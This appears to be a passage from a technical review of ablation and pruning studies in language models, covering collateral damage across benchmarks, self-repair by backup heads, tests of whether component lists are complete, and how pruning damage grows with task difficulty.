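Among the three benchmarks with four choices, the share lost rises slightly with difficulty, as the easy-task claim predicts, but the number of raw points lost falls. In five of the six models, MMLU and ARC Challenge both lost a larger share than HellaSwag. The exception is Qwen-2.5-7B, where HellaSwag lost the largest share because removing the coding or rhyming heads lowered its score by 9 to 10 points.

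All four benchmarks also require a choice rather than a long answer, so they might miss damage that builds up over many steps. The maths results offer a limited test of that. Without the five heads found with GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B lost 52% of its score on those word problems, which take several steps, and 71% of its score on bare sums. If errors simply compounded, the loss should have been larger on the word problems. Earlier work had found that two of the heads attend to the first and second numbers in a sum, so a test of bare sums probably depends on them more heavily. Llama-3.2-1B showed the reverse pattern, losing 69% on word problems and 4% on sums. In these results, the loss seems to depend more on which components a task uses than on how many steps it takes.

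*Thinking Sparks!* tested small models on contests of different difficulty after zeroing five to ten heads that had become active when the models learned to reason at length. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 11% of its score on AMC, a school mathematics contest, and 11% and 38% on two years of the harder AIME. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 4% on AMC but improved on both years of AIME. Each AIME set has only thirty problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and these results are too noisy to establish a trend.

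Removing any one of a few attention heads damages performance on almost every task. Bair and colleagues call these universal heads, and they usually sit in the first two layers. Removing one from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its GSM8K score from 78.5% to 1.3% and its HellaSwag score from 79.3% to 31.5%, which is close to chance, but lowered its MMLU score by only 0.2 points. Difficulty can't explain this difference, since MMLU is harder for the model than HellaSwag. A researcher who tested only on MMLU would have concluded that the removal was harmless.

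The search sometimes returns universal heads, which Bair and colleagues filtered out before measuring the effect on other tasks. The low damage they report therefore applies to the filtered list. Ablating every head the search returned could occasionally remove most of the model's abilities.

Bair and colleagues found a different problem in the smaller Llama models. One head in Llama-3.2-3B seemed to carry hazardous knowledge, because ablating it reduced accuracy on questions about biological weapons and similar subjects to chance. But ablating it also reduced accuracy on MMLU to chance, while leaving mathematics, coding and most other tasks nearly intact. Bair and colleagues suspect that the head handles the format of multiple-choice knowledge questions. If so, ablating it may have left the hazardous knowledge in place and only stopped the test from detecting it.

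### Heads whose removal improves a task

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, searched for heads that make a model worse at a task. They zero-ablated each head individually on one set of examples and kept the ten whose removal helped most. They then tried all 175 combinations of up to three of these heads. Removing the best combination raised accuracy on new examples in all twelve cases.

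| Task | SmolLM3 | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 70.4% → 83.5% | 89.5% → 90.9% | 68.0% → 74.3% |
| BoolQ | 82.6% → 84.9% | 80.2% → 82.4% | 78.7% → 81.3% |
| HellaSwag | 75.8% → 77.1% | 75.0% → 76.7% | 71.6% → 73.8% |
| MBPP | 50.4% → 52.0% | 60.4% → 62.2% | 47.8% → 53.0% |

The larger gains are convincing, and so are those on HellaSwag, because they were measured on about 10,000 test questions. The gain of 1.6 points on MBPP is eight programs out of 500 and could easily be luck.

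Nguyen and colleagues use a toy network that learns two tasks at once to explain how training could produce such heads. Let U, V and W be independent inputs that are each +1 or −1. In task A, the network sees U and V and must output bV, so it should ignore U. In task B, it sees U and W and must output aU + cW. The network must give U the same weight in both tasks. The best compromise is a weight of a/2, which leaves an average squared error of a²/4 on each task.

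They prove that gradient descent from small random weights concentrates each input's weight in one of the network's three heads, chosen at random. The head that gets U has a 2/3 chance of not getting V and the same chance of not getting W, so it carries only U with probability 4/9. Removing a head that carries only U eliminates the error on task A and raises the error on task B from a²/4 to a². With a = 2, the error on task A falls from 1 to 0 and the error on task B rises from 1 to 4.

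On this account, a head that hurts one task is there because the model needs it for another. Nguyen and colleagues say they haven't shown that this is the cause in real models, and they report only the improvement on the chosen task. Measuring the losses on other tasks would be the obvious check. Their results also make collateral damage harder to measure, because a benchmark score can stay the same if the ablation removes both a head that lowered it and one that raised it.

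Removing attention heads can help a model, but the benefit disappears if too many are removed. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to predict from a code model's attention patterns whether its next token would be right. They then zeroed increasing numbers of the heads that most influenced the classifier. For each task they used 1,000 completions the model had got right and 1,000 it had got wrong.

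Removing a few of these heads corrected more answers than it spoiled, for a net gain of up to 271. That gain depends partly on the even split between right and wrong answers, because a model that is usually right has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to lose. Removing more heads made performance collapse suddenly, and every correct answer became wrong, whereas removing the same number of randomly chosen heads caused a gradual decline.

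The point of collapse depended on the task. One task was to predict the end of a line of code, and another was to fill in quoted text, which the model usually has to infer because it doesn't appear elsewhere in the input. In the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 720 heads, performance on the quoted-text task collapsed after 100 or 200 heads were removed, depending on which end of the ranking they came from. Performance on the end-of-line task collapsed after 200 or 400. The harder task failed after half as many removals, which fits the easy-task claim. However, Katzy and colleagues selected the heads separately for each task, so the two removals weren't the same.

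### Larger networks and spare heads

Bair and colleagues conclude that abilities are more localised in larger models, because removing five heads lowers their scores more. This holds for mathematics in the Llama models if the loss is measured in points, which was 22.8, 40.8 and 40.6 from the smallest model to the largest. But the larger models lost a smaller share of their original scores (69%, 62% and 52%, in the same order). Five heads are also a smaller fraction of a larger model.

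Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found a much stronger effect of model size. They studied how two Pythia models use context to distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They disabled heads that attend from the ambiguous word to the word that clarifies its meaning, and compared the harm with that from disabling other heads in the same layers. The extra harm was about thirty times larger in the 14-million-parameter model than in the 410-million-parameter model, where it was undetectable in the layer that represented the meanings best.

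The larger model has 384 heads and the smaller has 24, so each head is a smaller part of the larger model. Rivière and Trott suggest that several heads in the larger model do overlapping work. If so, the wanted ability is redundant there, which is when Greenblatt expected a model to survive a removal. An unwanted property spread over as many heads would be equally hard to remove.

### When zero and mean ablation disagree

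Nearly all of these results come from zero ablation, which can do harm simply because zero is an unusual output for a head. Bair and colleagues repeated one experiment with mean ablation and found little difference. Removing the five maths heads lowered the GSM8K score by 36.3 points with mean ablation and 40.6 points with zero ablation. The drop on the other benchmarks was 1.0 point with both methods.

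The choice can matter much more when researchers want to know what a particular head does. An independent researcher studied how Gemma-2-2B continues repeated sequences, such as predicting B after "A B … A". The researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12, picked the feature that responded most specifically to this repetition, and ablated heads in that layer to see which ones drove that feature.

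| Head | Change in the feature, zero ablation | Change in the feature, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Under zero ablation, head 3 appeared to be the source of the feature. Under mean ablation, removing any of these four heads failed to lower the feature, and no head in the layer changed it by more than about 14%. The feature probably reacted to the unfamiliar zero rather than to the loss of anything head 3 had computed. The two methods sometimes agree, since a second feature fell by about 30% under both when head 6 was off. The researcher tested only one layer of one model and didn't try resample ablation, but checking the result with mean ablation takes little work and would have prevented a false positive.

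The same researcher also ablated growing numbers of the features that scored highest for repetition. The intact model continued the sequences correctly about 58% of the time.

| Features ablated | Points of accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 4.7 |
| 25 | 8.9 |
| 50 | 10.1 |

Removing fifty random features lowered performance by less than one point, so the selected ones clearly matter. But each has only a small effect. Removing the first five lowered performance by about half a point each, and the last 25 by only about a twentieth of a point each. With two more autoencoders, trained from different random starts, removing the top fifty lowered performance by 18.8 and 12.2 points. In the first run, someone who stopped searching when further removals made little difference would have left more than four-fifths of the ability in place.

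## How language models compensate for removed parts

Even after a complete search, part of an ability can outlast an ablation. When a component is turned off, every later component recomputes its output, and some may supply part of what the missing one did. This is called self-repair. It happens within a single run of the network and leaves the weights unchanged, unlike the recovery that can follow further training. Self-repair can make an ablation look less harmful than it is. It can also keep an unwanted property working after a researcher has removed every component that seemed to carry it.

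### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They measured performance by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

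Three late attention heads, called name movers, do most of the last step, which is to attend to the right name and copy it to the output. Two others, called negative name movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to.

Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removed information about the original names but kept the sentence structure. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Heads that had previously contributed little now wrote the right name to the output. The negative heads lowered the logit difference less, and one began to raise it.

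Wang and colleagues classified eight of the newly important heads as backup name movers. In the intact network, four of them behaved much like the name movers, two copied both names about equally, and two attended mainly to the repeated name, "John". A search for heads that resemble the name movers might therefore have found only half the backups.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the removal in a setup where the intact model's difference was 2.57. Removing the name movers reduced it to 2.29, a loss of 11%, while the combined direct effect of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that the backups were compensating, Gong and colleagues held them at their normal outputs while the name movers were off. The difference then fell by a further 0.57, so the change in the backups had made up for part of the loss.

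### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups were caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so would favour spare copies. But McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played (baseball).

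McGrath et al. (2023) compared each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer with the total effect of resample-ablating that layer. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. It should be at least as large, because an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it. But when they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.

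The MLPs compensate differently. In the intact model, several late MLPs lower the logit of the top answer, which cancels part of what the attention layers have added. When an attention layer adds less, these MLPs lower the logit by less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, this effect and the extra attention together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

After early ablations, later attention layers contributed more of the compensation than the MLPs did, but by layer 23 of 32 almost all of it came from the MLPs. At that layer, the size of the loss also explained 92% of the variation in the compensation. This figure measures how regular the compensation was, not how much of the loss it restored.

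Erasure and replacement can look the same in an ablation test. Suppose one layer adds x to the answer and a later layer erases it. Ablating the first layer changes nothing, because its contribution never reached the output. Now suppose the later layer instead adds x only when the first layer doesn't. Ablating the first layer again changes nothing, even though the intact network was using its contribution.

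### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is drastic, and both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore resample-ablated one head at a time on ordinary text from the Pile, a large training dataset. They tested several families of models and measured

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

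If an attention head adds 0.5 to the correct next token's logit and ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

They focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, since most heads matter on few tokens. Many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. After the same head was ablated, the rest of the network might restore almost nothing on one token and more than the whole loss on another, in which case the ablation improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of that effect hardly predicted how far the logit would fall.

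### Where the restored signal comes from

One source of repair is a head that normally suppresses an answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined one of the negative name movers on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", the model's earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. This copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

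When an ablation removes the heads that copy, the negative heads have less to suppress. On the task with two names, the two negative heads supplied 39% of the compensation among later heads when the name movers were ablated. Backup heads supplied much of the rest through a different mechanism.

Some MLP neurons also compensate when an attention head is removed. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Llama-7B and looked at the neuron that restored the most on each token. In over 40% of cases, that neuron alone restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect, although the layer has 11,008 neurons. These neurons had often been erasing part of the answer, and they erased less after the ablation. The neurons that compensate vary between prompts. In a test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens, so a researcher couldn't prevent this repair by removing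 a short fixed list of neurons.

The final rescaling step also contributes, though it isn't a backup of anything. Before computing logits, the network divides the running sum by a factor S that is proportional to its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller, so the network divides by a smaller factor S′ and everything that remains gets larger. If nothing else responds,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

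Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 2, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.2 − 2.04 = −1.84 instead of −2, so the rescaling restores 0.16. The rescaling favours whatever the network was already predicting, including unwanted outputs.

Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling restores around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. They consider this estimate rough because they had to cap extreme values on individual tokens to get a usable average. In one head of Pythia-160M, S was larger than S′ on 91% of the tokens tested with resample ablation and on all of them with zero ablation. To reduce this artefact, they recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the rescaling factor fixed.

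Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured all the sources of compensation in one experiment. They zero-ablated ten attention heads in GPT-2 XL that retrieve the right name, and the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. Other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51 logits of this, weaker copy suppression 0.32 and rescaling 0.14.

### Whether backups switch on or were being held back

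Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no waiting "backup" component switches on when another one fails. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found that one or two neurons in each model accounted for more than half of the verdict.

Instead of only deleting these main neurons' signal, they varied its strength, λ. At λ = 1 the neurons have their normal activity, and at λ = −1 they have the activity they would have on a matching statement with the opposite answer. At λ = 0 they are halfway between and carry no information about the answer. Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each later component contributed to the correct verdict, and fitted a straight line:

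contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the main signal is absent, and γ is its response to that signal. The measured contributions changed steadily as λ fell, whereas a component that responds only to a failure should stay flat and then rise abruptly. Of the 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, so they contributed more as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the results at two others with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

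On the two-name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the ablation could affect followed the same rule, and all seven had negative slopes. Gong and colleagues also saw the backup heads' response grow as they removed one, two and then three name mover heads, which fits a gradual response better than an all-or-nothing one.

This account may explain some of the noise. Zero, mean and resample ablation each move the signal to some value of λ, but that value differs between inputs and the experimenter doesn't choose it. Ahmad and colleagues attributed at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to rescaling, far less than Rushing and Nanda did. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because Ahmad and colleagues reversed a signal instead of deleting a head's output, and reversing a signal doesn't necessarily shrink the running sum. Their evidence from the four larger models covers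 only one kind of question and components chosen because they promote or suppress words about truth.

For a researcher removing an unwanted property, the value of "own" matters more than the choice between these descriptions. A component with own = 0.5 and γ = −0.5 contributes nothing in the intact network, where λ is 1, but contributes 0.5 once the main signal is gone. Ablating this component alone therefore shows no effect, even though it can preserve the property after the main signal is removed.

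If own = 0 and γ = −0.5, the component contributes −0.5 to the answer in the intact network and nothing after the removal. This change makes the measured loss smaller than the direct effect of the removed components, but the component can't sustain the property by itself, so self-repair doesn't always mean that a copy has survived.

### How an important head can look unimportant

Suppose a model favours an answer by 3 units, and a head supplies 2 of them directly. When a researcher ablates the head, a backup that had supplied nothing adds 1.4 units, so the margin falls by only 0.6. Ablating the backup while the head is working does not change the margin.

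| Ablated | Score afterwards | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | – |
| The head | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| The backup | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Both | 1.0 | 2.0 |

A researcher who measures the head's importance by the fall in score would attribute to it less than a third of its direct effect. With a cut-off of 1 unit, the researcher would class the head as unimportant, even though it supplied two-thirds of the score. A small fall in score after an ablation therefore doesn't show that the network wasn't using the component. It also doesn't show that the removal is harmless elsewhere, because the network may compensate on the test prompts but not on other text.

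If the score measures an unwanted property, such as a stereotype, a researcher with a cut-off of 0.5 would remove the head but keep the backup, and 80% of the property would remain. The backup had no measurable effect when the researcher made the list, so a slightly lower cut-off would not have caught it either.

McGrath and colleagues warn that more important components may be more robust to ablation, so ranking components by total effect can misrepresent how the intact network works. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about studies that only need to list the important components. They argue that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so losing part of the measured effect rarely changes which ones make the list. This is reasonable for the main components when the network only partly compensates for their removal, but a study could still miss a backup component whose measured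 effect is zero.

### Ablating again after the first removal

Testing components together can expose a backup, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Gong and colleagues avoid most of this work by starting from a set of components already known to matter, S, and testing every other component u twice:

growth = size of u's effect with S off − size of u's effect with S on

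The size of an effect is how much the ablation changes the probabilities of all possible next tokens. An irrelevant component has no effect in either test. A component with the same effect in both tests has a growth of zero, because the subtraction cancels its effect. A backup has a large growth. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly inactive backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activity, gradient and single-ablation effect, so no score based only on those measurements can distinguish them.

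The 141 heads other than the name movers include eight known backup name movers, which were used to test the method. Ranking the heads by single ablation put a random backup above a random other head 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. Ranking them by growth did so 94% of the time. That figure fell to 40% when the heads removed were other groups of three whose removal did similar overall damage.

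The subtraction also prevents false positives. Ranking heads only by their effect once the name movers are off scored 76%, because it also picks heads that matter for everything. Removing the name movers and the top eight heads from that ranking changed the model's predictions on unrelated text more than three times as much as removing the top eight by growth.

The list was still imperfect. Removing the eight heads chosen by growth gave a logit difference about 0.99 away from that of removing the known backups, only somewhat closer than the 1.24 for random heads. The evidence beyond this task is also modest. In twelve tests covering four kinds of heads, growth agreed with a separate measure of repair in eleven, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the method's choices completed an incomplete list of heads better than random ones did, but they beat a simpler choice,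 the next-strongest heads of the same type, in only five.

The slower search for rhyming heads also got much of its advantage from re-testing heads after each removal. Joint ablation helps check how large the problem is. Removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, which suggests that the separate tests had missed much of what these heads do.

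### Testing whether a list is complete

A list of components can reproduce a behaviour and still leave out many of the components that could produce it. Wang and colleagues distinguish these properties as faithfulness and completeness. A list C is faithful if the network performs about as well when everything outside C is ablated. It is complete if C and the whole network M also respond alike to further damage. For any set K of components taken from the list,

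incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

where F is the average logit difference. If C leaves out the backups and K contains the name movers, C without K fails but M without K still works, so the incompleteness is large.

Wang and colleagues' list of 26 heads scored within 0.46 of the whole network's 3.56. A simpler list, with no backup or negative heads, scored within 0.1, which makes it the better list if faithfulness is the only criterion.

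The completeness test can miss gaps because there are too many sets K for researchers to try them all. The 26-head list looked complete when K was a random set or a whole group of similar heads. But when Wang and colleagues built K one head at a time to maximize the mismatch, incompleteness reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The researchers had therefore not accounted for every part of this behaviour, even though it is one of the most closely studied in a small language model.

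Gong and colleagues measured incompleteness only for the removal of the name movers. It was 0.47 for a list without backups. Adding the eight heads with the most growth cut it to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave 0.50. Adding the known backups gave 0.30, so other heads probably help with the repair too.

Chen and colleagues' test, which ablates everything on the list, is closer to what someone removing a property needs. Their results also show that two searches may return different lists because, at an OR gate, a search that removes components one at a time discards whichever input it tests first and then has to keep the other. On the two-name task, lists of 1,000 connections from differently seeded runs of one such search differed in about 22 more places when the search used only the usual test than when it also used the reverse test. Disagreement between repeated searches is therefore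 an easily obtained sign that a list may be incomplete.

In GPT-2 small, the OR gates that Chen and colleagues found almost always joined attention heads with the same function. But gates whose inputs add up contributed considerably more to the output than the OR gates did. If unwanted properties are arranged in the same way, failing to remove a component would more often leave part of the property than all of it.

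### Larger models and harder tasks

Greenblatt's argument relied on heavy redundancy, which seems likely in large networks. Gupta and colleagues used the two-name task to test whether larger models compensate more. In each of six Pythia models, they zero-ablated enough heads to remove 0.5 logits of direct effect. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, restored slightly more than it had lost. The largest, with 12 billion, restored only about a quarter, leaving a loss of 0.38 logits.

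Much of the difference came from copy suppression. It normally lowered the right name's advantage by about 1.1 logits in the smallest model, so there was a lot of suppression to release, but by only 0.2 in the largest. The larger models had backups too, but their net response restored less. Rivière and Trott found that disabling heads did less harm in a larger model. The two results are compatible because a researcher must remove more heads from a larger model to cause the same initial loss.

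Backups still mattered in the largest model. In a second test, the direct loss was about 0.85 logits and the final loss was 0.58, which rose to 0.88 when Gupta and colleagues stopped the responding heads from adjusting. In the 1-billion-parameter model, one head accounted for 90% of the positive response from attention heads, while the 12-billion-parameter model needed 34 heads to reach that share. A larger network may therefore withstand an ablation less well and still have more backups to find, so surviving a removal is weaker evidence that copies were missed.

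None of these experiments compares self-repair on easier and harder tasks. Gupta and colleagues varied model size, but their task was easy for all six Pythia models, which chose the right name at least 99% of the time. Rushing and Nanda reported informally that models don't seem to compensate for the removal of some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token. They also suggested that complex tasks may be too demanding for several heads to duplicate. If so, self-repair would protect harder tasks less, but this is a conjecture.

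Uneven repair is a better-supported reason to expect more damage on harder tasks. Suppose an ablation removes 2 units and the network restores 1.4 on average. If it restores exactly 1.4 every time, an answer with a margin of 1.5 always survives. If it restores all 2 units on 70% of tokens and none on the rest, the average is the same, but the answer changes 30% of the time. A task with ten such steps in a row, each failing independently, would then succeed only about 3% of the time. With a margin of 3, every step would survive in both cases. An average measured on an easy task doesn't show which kind of repair is happening, so a test of collateral damage needs to include long tasks and narrow margins.

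## Pruning weights while task difficulty is varied

Pruning provides the largest set of experiments that apply the same removal to tasks of graded difficulty. Engineers prune a network to make it smaller or faster, usually by setting the weights that seem to matter least to zero. Sparsity is the share of weights set to zero. Apart from one experiment on memorised text, the experiments below don't target an unwanted property, so they measure how much damage a network tolerates, not how precisely a researcher could remove such a property.

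### Damage that the usual score misses

By 2023, several methods could remove half of a language model's weights with little effect on its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts ordinary text. *Sparsity May Cry*, a benchmark from that year, tested pruning on complex tasks instead. In *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) report that the leading methods fell short on this benchmark, and they build on its approach.

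Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Compressing LLMs*, built another such benchmark, LLM-KICK, and tested it on the Vicuna family of chat models. They counted a pruned model as matching the original if it lost no more than 5% of its score. Perplexity hardly changed up to a sparsity of 45% to 60%. On trivia questions, which the model had to answer from memory, models pruned with several of the methods matched the original at 20% to 25% sparsity, but none did at 30% to 35%. Scores on MMLU's multiple-choice questions fell more gradually. When the prompt included a document containing the answer, pruned models still did well at 50% sparsity or more.

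Providing a document makes a trivia question easier, but it also removes the need to recall the fact from memory. The pruned models may have failed without the document because the questions were harder or because pruning specifically damages stored facts.

### The Junk DNA experiments

Yin and colleagues hypothesized that the smallest weights of a pretrained model matter for difficult tasks, even though they look dispensable. They named the hypothesis after junk DNA, which biologists once thought useless. To test it, they ranked the weights by absolute value and set the smallest to zero in one step, without retraining in most of the tests.

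They repeated most of the tests with two methods that also consider what a weight does. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input. SparseGPT looks for a pruned weight matrix Ŵ that keeps a layer's outputs close to those of the original matrix W, by minimising

‖(W − Ŵ)X‖²

where X holds the layer's inputs on some sample text.

They varied difficulty in six ways, the first four within a single task and the last two across tasks.

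| What varies | Easier | Harder | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of fine-tuning data | Full dataset | Small sample | RoBERTa-Base |
| Answer options on MMLU | 2 | 4 | Vicuna-7B |
| Text supplied with a trivia question | Short passage around the answer | Long passage, or none | Vicuna-7B |
| Worked examples in an MMLU prompt | 5 | 0 | Vicuna-7B |
| Gap between human and model scores | PIQA (everyday physics) | OpenBookQA (school science) | Vicuna-13B |
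| Type of question | Multiple choice | Trivia without options | Vicuna-7B |

Removing 10% to 15% of the weights generally did little or no harm to performance on the easier tasks. At 14% sparsity, for instance, Vicuna-7B lost no accuracy on MMLU when given five worked examples, but lost some without them. In all six settings, performance fell more on harder tasks. The pruning methods Wanda and SparseGPT gave the same pattern and helped easy tasks more than hard ones.

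Yin and colleagues also report rank correlations of 0.975 to 1.0 for pruning, but these show only that more pruning does more damage at any given difficulty. The better evidence for their hypothesis is that performance fell more per weight removed as the tasks got harder.

One experiment fine-tuned RoBERTa models in four ways to test whether later training could repair the damage from pruning. In two versions, the small weights stayed in place and were either trained normally or frozen at their original values. In the other two, they were removed, either permanently or with the chance to grow back. The two versions that kept the small weights did best. Freezing 90% of the weights did not reduce performance on a sentiment task, and freezing up to 70% did not reduce it on two harder tests of common sense. The weights' original values evidently mattered more than the ability to change them during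 fine-tuning.

Yin and colleagues let the weights grow back, but this didn't restore the lost accuracy. They retrained only on the target tasks, which offer far less text than pretraining did, so their claim that the damage is irreversible is too strong. In *Are Sparse Neural Networks Better Hard Sample Learners?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that sparse networks trained on difficult examples often match or beat full ones, especially when data is scarce. So a hard task doesn't necessarily need every weight, but a network that has already learned to use certain weights may need them.

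### Whether the difficulty scales are independent of the damage

A difficulty scale can't explain the damage if it partly measures the same thing. Yin and colleagues defined the loss as

normalised drop = (pruned score − intact score) / intact score

This formula doesn't subtract chance accuracy, so its results aren't comparable when the number of answer options varies. Suppose a model scores 70% with two options and 50% with four, and pruning removes half of its above-chance accuracy on both. The scores fall to 60% and 37.5%, so the normalised drops are 14% and 25%. The harder version appears more fragile even though pruning did the same damage to both.

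The comparison with human scores has a similar flaw, because it defines difficulty as the human score minus the model's score, divided by the human score.

| Task | Humans | Vicuna-13B | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 95.0% | 78.4% | 17.5% |
| HellaSwag | 95.6% | 59.7% | 37.6% |
| OpenBookQA | 92.0% | 36.4% | 60.4% |

A task counts as difficult if the unpruned model scores low on it, but a low starting score also makes any given loss look larger as a percentage. A five-point loss would be 6% of the model's score on PIQA but 14% on OpenBookQA. Even before pruning, the model scored only 11 points above chance on OpenBookQA, which has four options.

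The difficulty scale based on the number of worked examples also depends on the model's score, because Yin and colleagues treated prompts with more examples as easier after seeing that the intact model did better on them. These scales still have some use, since the researchers measured the scores before pruning, and a low score usually goes with a narrow task margin, which should predict fragility. But the scales can't distinguish a task that is hard in itself from one that this model does badly.

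The amount of training data and the length of the supplied passage are cleaner measures of difficulty, since the researchers set both without looking at the model's score. The passage test is cleanest without the no-passage version, because removing the passage changes the task from reading to remembering. The study is therefore good evidence that pruning harms a network most where it already performed poorly, and weaker evidence that difficulty itself is the cause.

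### Removing whole layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed much larger parts. They looked for a block of layers that hardly changes the running sum passing through it, measured by the angle between the sum before the block, x, and the sum after it, y:

distance = (1/π) arccos(x · y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖))

They deleted the block with the smallest distance, connected the layers on either side, and usually fine-tuned the model briefly to repair the join.

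Removing layers barely changed accuracy on MMLU up to a threshold, beyond which accuracy fell abruptly to chance. The threshold was about 20% of the layers in Qwen models, 35% in Mistral-7B and 45% to 55% in Llama-2 models. However, removing any number of layers lowered performance on GSM8K word problems and HellaSwag sentence completions.

The result for GSM8K fits the easy-task claim, since its problems take several steps. HellaSwag fits less well, because it is multiple choice and was easier than MMLU for the six language models in the head-removal experiments. A model can also be damaged while its MMLU score stays flat. After the repair, the error in predicting ordinary text rose slowly and steadily with every layer removed, even in the range where MMLU barely moved.

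In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) investigated why arithmetic suffers. They removed a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained them on answers written by the intact versions. Llama-3.1-8B recovered about 90% of its original score on multiple-choice tasks but only 63% on tasks that require a written solution or program. Even when they retrained every remaining weight on GSM8K, Llama reached only 51.5% on new problems, down from 79.3% before the removal. Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 89.4% to 65.2%, and Mistral-7B fell from 46.1% to 11.3%.

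Small errors that build up over a long solution could explain this gap, so Shrestha and colleagues also tested short sums with single-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6. Average accuracy fell to 29%, where chance is 10%. After retraining, Llama still scored about 50%, compared with 60% originally. Pruning had therefore damaged the individual steps, and the loss would grow when a problem needed many of them.

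One pruned model's solution shows the same thing. The model planned the steps correctly and worked out that a farmer had 32 chickens laying 6 eggs each per day, but it multiplied incorrectly and gave the total as 364 instead of 192.

### Reasoning models on easy and hard benchmarks

Recent models often write out thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, so they can attempt much harder tasks. Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, pruned such a model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, using SparseGPT. They tested it on four tasks:

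- Temporal Sequences asks when a person could have gone somewhere, given their schedule.
- FOLIO asks whether a conclusion follows from a set of statements.
- AIME is a hard school mathematics contest.
- MuSiQue asks questions that combine several facts, which the model had to recall from memory.

| Sparsity | Temporal Sequences | FOLIO | AIME 2024 | MuSiQue (word overlap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
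| 0% | 100.0 | 78.8 | 63.3 | 21.8 |
| 30% | 99.6 | 79.3 | 63.3 | 21.4 |
| 40% | 98.8 | 73.9 | 56.7 | 13.8 |
| 50% | 97.2 | 70.9 | 26.7 | 12.8 |
| 60% | 95.6 | 65.0 | 0.0 | 6.4 |
| 70% | 15.6 | 49.8 | 0.0 | 2.2 |

This is some of the clearest support for the easy-task claim. At 50% sparsity, the model lost 4% of its above-chance accuracy on Temporal Sequences, a set of scheduling puzzles, 17% on FOLIO and 58% on AIME. At 60%, it still solved nearly every scheduling puzzle, but its correct AIME answers fell from 19 to none. The scores come from single runs, but that drop is far too large to be noise.

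Zhang and colleagues inferred that AIME is the hardest of the three reasoning tasks partly from its larger drop. This is circular, but ranking the tasks by the intact model's scores gives the same order. The drops no longer follow that order at 70% sparsity, where the model fell below chance on the easiest task but kept about a third of its above-chance accuracy on FOLIO.

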